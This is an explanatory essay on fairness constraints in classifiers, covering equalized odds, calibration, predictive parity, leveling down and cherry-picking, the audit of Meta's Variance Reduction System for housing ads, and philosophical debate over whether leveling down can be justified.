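Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which means they must be at the same point on a ROC plot. If each group has an ordinary threshold, that can happen only where the two groups' ROC curves meet. The curves are guaranteed to meet only at their two ends, where the classifier accepts everyone or rejects everyone.

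If the lender accepts only some of the people at one score, its true and false positive rates fall on the straight line between two rows of the table. The lines for A and B happen to cross, and the most profitable crossing has a true positive rate of 64 percent and a false positive rate of 16 percent. To reach it, the lender accepts everyone in A at 0.9 and about 11 of the 30 at 0.6, and everyone in B at 0.9 and 0.6 and about 2 of the 30 at 0.3. It chooses at random only among people with the same score, so it does not cherry-pick.

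For other decision makers, the groups' curves may have no such crossing. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that with more than two groups, the curves are very unlikely to all meet at a single point other than the ends. Dividing people by both race and sex produces more than two groups.

Suppose instead that A and B each have 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, but the score is more informative about A.

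| | A at 0.9 | A at 0.1 | B at 0.7 | B at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted with no constraint | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Accepted under equalized odds | 75 | 25 | 100 | 0 |

With no constraint, the true and false positive rates are 90 and 10 percent in A, and 70 and 30 percent in B. The score is not accurate enough in B to match A's rates, so the most profitable solution worsens A's rates to match B's. This is equivalent to using the score for half of A's applicants and tossing a coin for the rest. The solution is both leveling down and cherry-picking, because the lender refuses 25 of A's applicants who score 0.9 and accepts 25 who score 0.1, while nothing changes for anyone in B.

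Hardt and colleagues give a general method for reaching any point below a group's curve. The decision maker sets two thresholds for the group, accepts everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability. Within that middle band, someone can be refused while a lower scorer from the same group is accepted.

They applied this to their 2003 credit data, which had four racial groups, and chose the bands that contained the fewest people. Under equalized odds, the lender earned 80.2 percent of the maximum profit, less than under equal opportunity but more than under demographic parity. With one threshold for everybody, it earned 99.3 percent. Equalized odds cost so much because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one it predicted worst. Reliable borrowers in every group also found it slightly harder to get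 a loan. Equal opportunity needs no such lottery because it fixes only the true positive rate, and a smooth curve passes through every possible value of that rate.

### Withholding predictions to keep a score calibrated

Judges and doctors often see the score itself, and they need it to be calibrated in every group. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked how much error-rate fairness is possible when scores must stay calibrated.

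Pleiss and colleagues measure errors in the scores rather than in yes-or-no decisions. The generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among qualified people, and the generalized false positive rate is the average score among unqualified people. When base rates differ, calibrated scores can equalize both rates across groups only if the scores predict perfectly. They therefore require groups to match on only one quantity, which can be either rate or a weighted sum of the two.

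Their method leaves the scores of the group with the higher rate alone and makes the other group's scores less informative. It picks a random fraction α of the better-served group and gives each of those people the group's base rate instead of their own score:

α = (rate in worse-served group − rate in better-served group) / (rate in better-served group if everyone gets the base rate − rate in better-served group)

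The scores stay calibrated because the people picked are a random sample of their group, so the share who are qualified equals the group's base rate.

For the original lender, the generalized false negative rate is 30 percent in A and 46 percent in B. If everyone in A had a score of 0.53, A's rate would be 47 percent. So α is about 0.16 divided by 0.17, and the lender has to discard the scores of 93 of A's 100 members. This widens the gap in generalized false positive rates, because A's rises from 34 to 52 percent while B's stays at 24 percent.

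The lender's threshold is 0.5, so it accepts everyone whose score it has replaced with 0.53, including people who originally scored 0.1. It still refuses someone in A whose score of 0.3 it kept. The share of qualified people who get a loan rises from 85 to 99 percent in A and stays at 62 percent in B, so equalizing the average scores widens the gap in loans from 23 to 37 percentage points.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error rates, assuming that nobody can improve the scores of the worse-served group. The reason is that calibration ties a group's two rates together:

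generalized false negative rate = (1 − base rate) / base rate × generalized false positive rate

Once the constraint fixes one rate, this equation fixes the other. Requiring a second equality as well would again leave only perfect scores.

They tested the method on three data sets:

| Data | Groups | What had to be equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census records, 14 features | Women and men | Generalized false negative rate | Possible, but the false positive gap widened |
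| Heart disease, 906 adults | Middle-aged people and seniors | Weighted errors, with a missed case counting three times as much as a false alarm | Possible with little change |
| COMPAS scores | Black and white defendants | Generalized false positive rate | Impossible |

The heart data needed little change because the groups' weighted errors were already nearly equal. With COMPAS, replacing every white defendant's score with the average reoffending rate for white defendants would have discarded all the information in the individual scores and still left their false positive rate below that of Black defendants.

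Pleiss and colleagues object to their own solution because it makes the scores strictly worse for one group and withholds predictions from randomly chosen members of that group. In the COMPAS case, they recommend better data or features for the group with more errors.

### Predictive parity can favor the weakest applicants

Under predictive parity, accepting weak applicants can be profitable without any lottery. Suppose accepting someone is worth p − 0.5, where p is their probability of success. Group A has 1,000 people, all at 0.6. Group B has 80 people at 0.9 and 30 at 0.4. With no constraint, the decision maker accepts all of A and the 80 stronger members of B, for a gain of 132. Precision is then 60 percent in A and 90 percent in B. Precision in A stays at 60 percent however many people the decision maker accepts there, so parity requires B's precision to fall to 60 percent.

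| Choice in B | Accepted at 0.9 | Accepted at 0.4 | Precision | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80 | 0 | 90% | 32 |
| Accept everyone | 80 | 30 | 76% | 29 |
| Smallest selection that meets the constraint | 2 | 3 | 60% | 0.5 |
| Most profitable selection that meets the constraint | 20 | 30 | 60% | 5 |

No ordinary threshold works, because even accepting everyone in B leaves precision at 76 percent. The decision maker has to take three people at 0.4 for every two at 0.9. Its best option is to accept all 30 of B's weaker members and only 20 of B's 80 strongest. It refuses 60 strong applicants, 54 of whom would have been qualified. The decision maker's total gain falls to 105, and nobody in A is better off.

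Baumann and colleagues explain why the solution starts from the bottom. Once precision is fixed at 60 percent, each accepted person is worth 0.1 on average, so the gain depends only on how many people the decision maker accepts. B's average is above 60 percent, and its strongest members raise the average fastest. Leaving them out makes room for the most people. In general, the best rule for a group is an ordinary threshold if the required precision is above the group's base rate. If the required precision is below the base rate but accepting people is still profitable, the best rule is an upper-bound threshold, which accepts everyone below a cut-off and refuses everyone above it. (The example splits the people at 0.9 only because so many of them have the same score.)

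The optimization also sets the precision that both groups must have, and the result depends on their relative sizes. In one simulation, a repaid loan earned 7 and a default cost 3, so lending was profitable above a repayment probability of 0.3. The base rate of repayment was 39 percent in the worse-off group and 60 percent in the better-off group. When the groups were equal in size, the most profitable common precision was 60 percent. The lender used ordinary thresholds of 0.44 for the worse-off group and 0.08 for the better-off group, so the constraint held the worse-off group to a higher standard. When the better-off group was a tenth as large as the other, the most profitable common precision fell to 56 percent. The lender then accepted everyone in the better-off group with a repayment probability of up to 0.84 and refused everyone above that.

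So the people at risk are the strongest members of a small group with a high base rate. There is little evidence that this happens outside simulations. Baumann and colleagues also tested real COMPAS data, where a positive decision meant detention, with three ways of weighing the errors, and none produced an upper-bound threshold. When failing to detain a reoffender counted ten times as much as a needless detention, predictive parity led to detaining white defendants whose predicted risk was above 0.27 and all others above 0.05. They note that if the nonwhite group had been much smaller, the best rule under predictive parity would have released its most dangerous members.

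They also studied sufficiency, which requires both precision and the share of qualified people among those refused to be equal across groups. They prove that in every group but one, the best rule satisfying sufficiency, if one exists, rejects some people while accepting less-qualified members of the same group.

### Dividing a population like a cake

Favier and Calders place these results in a more general theory based on cake-cutting, the mathematics of dividing something among people who value its parts differently. Here the cake is the population, and the two players are the labels "accept" and "refuse". A slice's value is the number of qualified people in it for "accept", and the number of unqualified people for "refuse". A classifier divides the cake between the two labels.

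Each classifier is then a point, with the share of people it correctly refuses on the horizontal axis and the share it correctly accepts on the vertical axis. Results from cake-cutting show that the achievable points form a convex region with threshold rules on its outer edge. That edge is the best possible ROC curve, mirrored and rescaled. A classifier inside the edge cherry-picks, because another classifier could both correctly accept more people and correctly refuse more.

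A constraint can keep a solver inside the edge if every move toward the edge changes the constrained statistic. Under demographic parity, the solver can swap accepted people for better ones in the same group until it reaches the edge. Equal opportunity fixes the correct acceptances but lets the solver refuse more unqualified people. A constraint on the false positive rate alone fixes the correct refusals but lets the solver accept more qualified people. Favier and Calders prove in their Theorem 8 that these three constraints always have a best solution without cherry-picking. This extends the result of Corbett-Davies and colleagues to any performance measure that never falls when both kinds of correct decision increase. Equalized odds fixes both correct acceptances and correct refusals, so the solver can't increase either.

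Precision differs because it rises with both correct acceptances and correct refusals. If the solver correctly accepts more people, it can hold precision constant only by correctly refusing fewer. Moving toward the edge therefore now involves a tradeoff, and the best solution may lie short of the edge.

Theorem 9 makes this general. It applies if:

- the statistic that has to be equal is strict, meaning that it improves whenever the classifier does, as precision does;
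- the population can be divided as finely as one likes;
- the statistic is not the same for every threshold rule.

Then there is some way of dividing the population into two groups, and some performance measure, for which every best solution cherry-picks.

The proof constructs such a case by splitting the population into a large majority and a small minority whose labels are slightly harder to predict. Because the majority is so large, changing its decisions is never worthwhile, and the minority has to match the value of the statistic that suits the majority. This confines the minority to a downward-sloping line through its region. The proof then uses a performance measure whose highest value on that line lies inside the region instead of on the edge, so the solver selects that interior point.

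Favier and Calders acknowledge that because they are free to choose both the groups and the performance measure in their proof, it doesn't show that a particular bank or university will run into the problem. When they formalized the university example with a fixed cost per student, the best solution was to admit no women whenever that cost exceeded the required precision. They expect cherry-picking to arise fairly often because data on minorities are often poorer. That makes the split in the proof realistic, but not necessarily the performance measure. The result of Baumann and colleagues is narrower but more worrying in this respect, because it requires only an ordinary measure of profit.

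### Sorting by irrelevant features

The solutions that Theorem 8 guarantees may need a different threshold for each group, so the decision maker has to know each person's group. Anti-discrimination law can make it risky to use that information. Some methods therefore use group labels to train a model but not to make decisions with it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes and show that they can cherry-pick even under demographic parity.

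Their simplest experiment simulated 2,000 job applicants, using 70 percent of them for training and the rest for testing. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, and an applicant with ten years had about an even chance of being hired. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so an ordinary model hired men far more often. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but differed between men and women. The constrained model came close to parity by giving weight to hair length. It rejected some short-haired women the ordinary model would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men the ordinary model would have rejected.

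Suppose the lender may not use group membership but knows which brand of phone each applicant has. At every score, 80 percent of B and 20 percent of A have one particular brand, which does not predict repayment. The most profitable way to equalize acceptance rates is to be more lenient with applicants who have that brand and stricter with the rest. The lender then accepts 38 people from each group.

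| People in B | Accepted with no constraint | Accepted under parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, any phone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.6, common brand in B | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| 0.6, other phone | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.3, common brand in B | 0 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| 0.3, other phone | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.1, any phone | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Four people in B lose loans because of a constraint meant to help their group, while 12 people who are half as likely to repay get them. The lender also gains less, 30.8 compared with 36 when it can set a threshold for each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that at the same acceptance rates, a model without the group label is never more accurate than one with group thresholds, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

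If redundant encoding fully reveals group membership, a sufficiently flexible model can apply group thresholds indirectly. This removes the reordering within groups, but the result is then the same as using the group label openly. Lipton and colleagues add that practitioners using these methods have a reason to collect features that predict only group membership, since such features improve the model's performance under the constraint.

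The hair experiment is artificial, but Lipton and colleagues also showed the effect on university admissions data, to which they had added bias, and on several public data sets. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how it could affect students. A model can reach parity by favoring applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in fields with more men, such as machine learning. This puts a woman who wants to study machine learning at a disadvantage because her choice of field is less typical of women. The paper warns that such a model could reinforce the injustice it was supposed to reduce, once people respond to the incentives it creates.

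### Are the mistakes deliberate?

Favier and Calders write that an optimized model makes mistakes "on purpose". That reasonably describes the university staff, who choose the 20 women because they know the women will drop out. It is less apt for a solver, which compares totals without identifying the refusal of a strong applicant as a mistake.

It would also be wrong to call these mistakes accidental. A lender with too little data on B chooses badly because it cannot tell its applicants from B apart. In the predictive parity example, the solver has the correct probabilities and refuses 60 people with probabilities of 0.9 because those probabilities are high, so more accurate scores would not help. The women rejected for short hair fall in between, since the model ranks them below less experienced women only because it is not given their gender.

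Responsibility can also change over time. A team that has never checked who was accepted within each group may not know that its model cherry-picks. If the team finds out and keeps the model because the fairness measure looks good, the mistakes become deliberate.

### Does a lottery wrong anyone?

Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to deciding anything in health care or criminal justice by coin toss. Part of that objection is easy to answer. In the equalized-odds example, nobody has singled out the 25 people who lose. Everyone in A at 0.9 has the same 75 percent chance, three times the chance of someone at 0.1.

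Replacing the coin with a fixed rule would not solve the problem either. Favier and Calders cite a 1951 theorem showing that when a population can be divided finely enough, a fixed rule can produce the same numbers of correct and incorrect decisions as any lottery. For instance, the lender could refuse the people in A at 0.9 who were born in the first three months of the year. That would be just as arbitrary, and the lender could more easily aim a fixed rule at people it dislikes. If a constraint does require the lender to refuse some good applicants, an open lottery is probably the fairest way to choose them.

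It also matters how different the people in the lottery are. Scores are rarely precise enough to separate a person who scores 0.61 from one who scores 0.62, so a draw between them does little wrong to either, even though it counts as cherry-picking. But if someone who scores 0.1 can beat someone who scores 0.9, the draw ignores a difference that everyone involved knows about.

People who lose such a draw can complain that their loss does nothing for group B, which is a stronger objection than the draw's randomness. Pleiss and colleagues make a similar point about withheld predictions. A method that spread the burden more evenly would still make at least as many errors, and each one would harm somebody.

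Hardt and colleagues count the incentive to predict better in favor of equalized odds, and that incentive is strong in the lending example. If the lender made its score as informative about B as it is about A, its gain would rise from 80 to 160, because it could also stop the lottery in A. With no constraint, the same improvement would raise its gain only from 120 to 160. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting decisions in this way only when better features and more data are no longer an option. But if the lender cannot improve its score, the incentive has no effect, and the 25 people at 0.9 have lost their loans without anyone benefiting.

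## What happened when a legal settlement set a parity target for Meta's ads?

In Meta's case, a legal settlement set a parity target for an advertising system in daily use, and independent researchers later tested the results.

The case began in 2018, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Meta, then called Facebook, over housing ads. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithms then select which of those people see it, based on predictions of who will respond. The government alleged that these predictions relied partly on race and sex, so the people who saw a housing ad differed from the audience the advertiser had chosen. The Justice Department sued on June 21, 2022, and filed a settlement the same day. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the lawsuit as the department's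 first against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied liability and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, according to the department's case page.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. It did not set targets for the system, and it would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on them. In January 2023, they agreed on targets, which extended the settlement to June 27, 2026, and Meta turned the system on for US housing ads. By October, Meta had voluntarily added employment and credit ads, Austin (2023) reported for the company in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*.

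### The variance formula and the targets

The settlement counts impressions, meaning single displays of an ad to a user. The eligible audience for an ad is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that this audience received in those 30 days, so someone who saw 3,000 ads counts ten times as much as someone who saw 300. The group's delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. Then:

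variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50 percent, but 60 percent of an ad's impressions go to women. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10 percent. Moving a tenth of the ad's total impressions from women to men would reduce it to zero. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postal codes.

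Zero variance is a version of demographic parity, because the ad then makes up the same fraction of all the ads each group sees. The settlement's limit is a variance of 10 percent, which still allows large disparities. In the example, men see the ad only two thirds as often as women, which would fail the four-fifths rule if it applied. A group with an eligible ratio of 10 percent could receive no impressions at all, and the variance would still be only 10 percent.

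The settlement requires a set share of housing ads to stay within the limits, and its documents call this share coverage. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set coverage targets that rose in three stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks every four months whether Meta meets them. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the department approved the choice. The table combines the targets with the coverage in Guidehouse's first report and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

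| Limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Coverage, first report | Target from December 2023 | Coverage, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they used totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's process on synthetic data and concluded that sampling and the noise Meta adds for privacy did not change whether Meta met the targets. Guidehouse received no information about what the ads cost.

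### How a change in bids reduces variance

Meta sells each chance to show an ad in an automatic auction. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids for them. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win. Its machine-learning module uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement to choose whether to raise or lower the bid. The module does not receive the user's race or sex.

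In an invented example, a housing ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05. Its estimated action rate is 2 percent for women and 1 percent for men, so its total value is 0.25 for women and 0.15 for men. If the best competing ad is worth 0.20 in every auction, the housing ad reaches only women. Multiplying its bid for men by 1.6 reduces the variance by raising the ad's value to 0.21, so men start to see it. The variance also falls if the bid for women is multiplied by 0.7, but this lowers the ad's value to 0.19, so women stop seeing it and men still don't see it.

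### What the settlement permits

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova examined the settlement's terms and found three ways to meet its targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

One way to meet the target without reaching men and women equally is to show the ad repeatedly to the same people. If 100 men see a housing ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, both sexes receive 100 impressions. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have learned about the home. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad, instead of impressions.

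Meta could also meet the target by choosing which ads miss the limit. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts the same toward coverage as one with a million. The 81 percent target for race lets Meta exempt 19 percent of ads, and it could pick the largest. To estimate the effect, the researchers used about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19 percent of these ads accounted for 78.9 percent of the 1.3 billion impressions, whereas a random 19 percent would account for about 19 percent. The 5 percent limit for race allows 39 percent of ads to miss, and the largest 39 percent accounted for 90.3 percent of impressions.

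These figures are for the worst case and depend on the assumption that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do. There is no evidence that Meta has exempted large ads on purpose. Guidehouse's 2024 figures are slight evidence against this, because coverage for race at the 10 percent limit was 85.5 percent among ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 83.8 percent among all ads with at least 300. But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is small, so this comparison reveals little about the largest ones. Guidehouse receives the impression counts for every ad and could check the largest ads, as the researchers recommend.

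Meta could also meet the targets by showing an ad to fewer people. Suppose the eligible audience is half women and half men, but an ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men. Cutting the women's impressions to 400 reduces the variance from 10 percent to zero without showing the ad to more men. The targets don't prevent total impressions from falling, so they permit leveling down.

Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the audit, that the system covers only race and sex, not combinations of the two. An ad could therefore have no variance by race or by sex and still reach no Black women, as in the example of fairness gerrymandering.

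### Thirty-six paired ads

Imana and colleagues bought ads to find out what Meta's system does in practice. They ran each ad twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20, once labeled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label.

None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads and may reject those who do not. The researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad to white men. Each audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so for the lists used to measure race, the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred race from where the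 ad appeared. Six ads, two attributes and three audiences made 36 pairs.

The system reduced variance by race from above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons to below 10 percent in all 18, and below 5 percent in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 comparisons.

However, turning the system on also lowered the ads' mean reach by 9.82 percent and raised the average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 percent. The lower reach explains most of the cost increase, because reaching 9.82 percent fewer people for the same $20 makes each person about 11 percent more expensive to reach.

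For the hair ad, the researchers also reported reach within each group. Both groups lost reach in four of the six comparisons, one between Black and white people and three between women and men. In a fifth, one group lost substantial reach and the other did not gain a corresponding amount. These are the corrected results, as the first published version miscalculated the figures for men.

In the four cases, both groups lost reach. This is worse than the leveling down that a profit-maximizing lender chooses, which leaves the worse-off group where it was. The cases show that the system can have this effect, but they involve one product and small, brief campaigns, so they don't show how often it happens.

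### How far the experiments can be trusted

The two ads in each pair went to different people, since identical ads aimed at the same people would have bid against each other. Some of the difference within a pair may therefore come from other advertisers competing for one audience and not the other. Repeating each test on three random audiences reduces this problem but does not remove it. Any other effect of selecting the housing label would also be counted as an effect of the Variance Reduction System.

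Outsiders also cannot see the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads with the system on. This gave 42 percent Black and 58 percent white, and 45 percent male and 55 percent female. The method partly assumes what they wanted to test, because comparing ads with their own average tends to make them look close to the baseline. They had some independent support, though. Meta could match only some of the voters to accounts, and the researchers estimated that the matched audiences were 43 percent Black and 45 percent male. The results for reach and cost do not depend on this baseline.

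It is also unclear how well results from $20 ads apply to large housing campaigns, which run longer and give the system more time to adjust. In the experiments, the system began to have an effect only after a few hours.

Another test suggests that the legal target mattered. The researchers ran the hair ad again on three audiences, this time labeled as an employment or credit ad. Meta says it uses the system for those ads too, but the settlement's targets do not apply to them. Under the housing label, 43 to 44 percent of impressions went to Black users. Under the other two labels, the share was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without the system, and variance stayed above 10 percent. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica in 2022 that removing algorithmic bias was "a question of will". The difference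 between the labels fits that view, although the test covered only one product.

### When competition between advertisers makes leveling down cheapest

In the simulations by Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, fairness rules for online ads risked leveling down when one group cost more to reach. This can happen even if men and women are equally interested in the ad.

For example, an employer might value each view of a job ad at 10 cents, whoever sees it. Men and women have equal eligible ratios. The employer can reach 600 men and 300 women for 4 cents each. Cosmetics companies are also bidding for the next 300 women, so reaching those women costs 18 cents each. Reaching anyone else costs too much to consider.

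| What the platform does for the employer | Men | Women | Employer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores parity | 600 | 300 | $54 |
| Shows the ad to fewer men | 300 | 300 | $36 |
| Keeps the total at 900 | 450 | 450 | $33 |
| Shows the ad to more women | 600 | 600 | $30 |

The employer loses 6 cents of net gain for each man who no longer sees the ad and 8 cents for each extra woman who does. A platform that pursues the employer's gain under a parity rule will therefore show the ad to 300 fewer men and to no additional women. If the price of showing the ad to each extra woman were below 16 cents, the employer would lose less by adding women than by giving up men. At 12 cents, for instance, showing the ad to 300 more women would reduce its net gain by only $6. Leveling down is thus most likely where competition for one group is strong and the advertiser places only a modest value on each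 view.

The Variance Reduction System has no rule to keep total impressions from falling, the safeguard that Baumann and colleagues' simulations suggested. However, the example explains only part of what the audit found. If Meta had merely withheld impressions, some of each budget would have gone unspent. But cost per person rose by about as much as reach fell, so the advertisers seem to have spent roughly the same money on fewer people. Higher bids for people who were expensive to reach could have caused this, but Meta does not disclose its bids, so the auditors cannot confirm it.

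An auction can also be designed to avoid most of these losses, at least under the conditions tested by Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019). In *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, they worked out the auction that earns the platform the most revenue while limiting how unevenly each ad reaches different groups. In their tests, even perfect balance cost the platform little revenue. The mix of people who saw each ad changed, but advertisers reached about as many users as before.

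### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method on Meta. They divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with that of a single $20 campaign that used the Variance Reduction System. They made 36 comparisons with the same six ads.

In the vast majority of cases, splitting the budget reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men, and cost less per person. The researchers conclude that the lower reach under Meta's system comes from how Meta built it, not from the aim of the settlement.

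That conclusion is reasonable for ads like these, but the comparison was with Meta's system, so it doesn't show that balanced delivery costs no more than ordinary delivery. Splitting the budget also equalizes spending, not views. If $10 buys 2,000 views from men but 1,000 from women, men receive two thirds of the impressions. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, the variance is about 17 percent, which is over the limit. The researchers acknowledge that an equal split does not guarantee equal impressions, and they present the method as a sign that better ones exist, not as a finished replacement.

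It would also be hard for advertisers to use. They often do not know the race of the people they want to reach, and Meta does not let US advertisers target housing, employment or credit ads by gender. Each added attribute also multiplies the number of campaigns. However, Meta could divide budgets for them, using the race estimates it already makes. Advertisers could then see how much of their money went to each group, which they cannot see under the Variance Reduction System.

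### Meta's account and the end of court oversight

Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights, described the system as a way to make the people who see an ad more closely reflect the people eligible to see it. He wrote that approaches to fairness in digital advertising were still evolving and that the company could not wait for consensus. His updates, which predate the audit, cite the reviewer's findings as evidence that the system works. The updates are accurate about compliance, but the reviewer's measure cannot detect the fall in reach that the audit found.

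The settlement's four-year term was due to end on June 27, 2026. Meta had to run the system, and the court could enforce the targets, only during that term, although the two sides could jointly ask the court to change the agreement. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system has continued since then. If the term ended as planned, Meta can now weaken the system or switch it off. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its ads, and the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations expired with the term. Outsiders could check whether the system is still working by running the paired ads again, since the method uses only tools available to any advertiser.

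## Can leveling down be justified?

A lung cancer screening system can equalize recall by missing 15 more cancers among white patients, without finding any more among Black patients. Philosophers were debating this kind of equality long before such systems existed. American courts have also had to decide whether a city or legislature may end discrimination by withdrawing a benefit from everyone.

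### The objection and the replies to it

In the 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit separated two reasons for wanting equality. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, so removing it improves the outcome. Deontic egalitarians want equality for some other moral reason, usually that unequal treatment is unjust.

The leveling-down objection applies to the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If that is true, removing inequality must be an improvement in one respect, however it happens. Parfit imagines a natural disaster in which the better off lose all their extra resources and nobody gains. A telic egalitarian has to say that the disaster made things better in one way. Someone who also regrets inequalities in natural endowments has to say that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better, even if it did nothing for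 the blind.

Most egalitarians are pluralists, who also care how well off people are, so they can say that blinding the sighted would be far worse overall. Temkin gives this answer in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Parfit had already pointed out that this does not answer the objection, which is that there would be nothing good about blinding them.

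Temkin therefore attacks the assumption behind the objection, that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for no one. He calls this the Slogan. In one of his counterexamples, evil people fare better than saints in the afterlife. The saints are no worse off than they would be if the sinners got what they deserved, and the sinners are better off, yet something seems wrong. In another, a generation lives for today and uses up its resources. Its choices also affect who is born later, so the people who inherit the damage would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, the policy is arguably worse for none of them, but it still seems bad.

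Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan by arguing that freedom, rights and virtue can all be explained by how they affect people, while equality of outcome cannot. Temkin also mentions a more cautious position, that equality has value in some circumstances but not in others. Someone who holds this position could value equal recall at 85 percent but not at zero.

Anyone choosing a classifier doesn't need to settle most of this debate, because Parfit and Temkin agree that the blinding would be worse overall. The practical disagreement is about how much loss equality can outweigh, and Parfit concedes that pluralists have no principled way to decide. A pluralist might accept losing a tenth of a point of accuracy to close a large gap but refuse to miss 15 cancers. The case for equality is weaker still when a method makes both groups worse off, as often happens with image classifiers.

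### Priority and sufficiency

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, according to which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone badly off matters more because of that person's own condition, whether or not anybody else is doing better. On this view, closing a gap by making better-off people worse off is in no way good.

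Under the priority view, the better off may still have to give up a lot. Parfit takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a family can move to a city where a disabled child would get special treatment or to a suburb where a healthy child would flourish. In Parfit's illustrative numbers, the healthy child would be at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child would be at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. If the family chooses the city, the healthy child loses 5 and the disabled child gains 1. The priority view supports that choice if each unit of benefit matters more than five times as much for the disabled child as for the healthy child, but it would not support the choice if the disabled child gained nothing.

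The sufficiency view is that everyone should have enough for a good life, and that inequalities above that level are acceptable. Part of its appeal is that it avoids a problem with the priority view. In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) objects that the priority view can favor a small benefit to well-off people over a substantial benefit to people who are even better off.

The table applies these views to the cancer example. It ignores the ten false alarms that the change would avoid.

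| View | What matters | Lowering white patients' recall from 85 to 70 percent to match Black patients' |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equality alone | An improvement |
| Pluralist egalitarian | Equality and well-being | Better in one respect, but worse overall unless equality outweighs 15 missed cancers |
| Priority | Benefits, above all to the worse off | Worse, and closing the gap counts for nothing |
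| Sufficiency | Everyone having enough | Worse, because a missed cancer can leave someone without enough |

The priority and sufficiency views apply to people, not to group rates. A white patient whose cancer goes unnoticed is in as much danger as a Black patient whose cancer does. Both views therefore give a strong reason to find more cancers but little direct reason to make the two rates equal. Group membership matters if it is a sign that someone is worse off in other ways, for instance because Black patients have less access to treatment. That would justify spending more to find Black patients' cancers, but it would not justify missing cancers in other patients. A minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for every group's rate, is similar to the sufficiency view, though it still applies to groups rather than people.

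### Equality as a duty

A defender of parity can also argue that whoever runs a classifier has a duty to treat groups fairly, whether or not closing a gap makes the outcome better. This is a deontic view, so the leveling-down objection does not apply to it. A hospital could owe Black and white patients equally good screening even if closing the gap by missing more cancers would not make the outcome better in any way.

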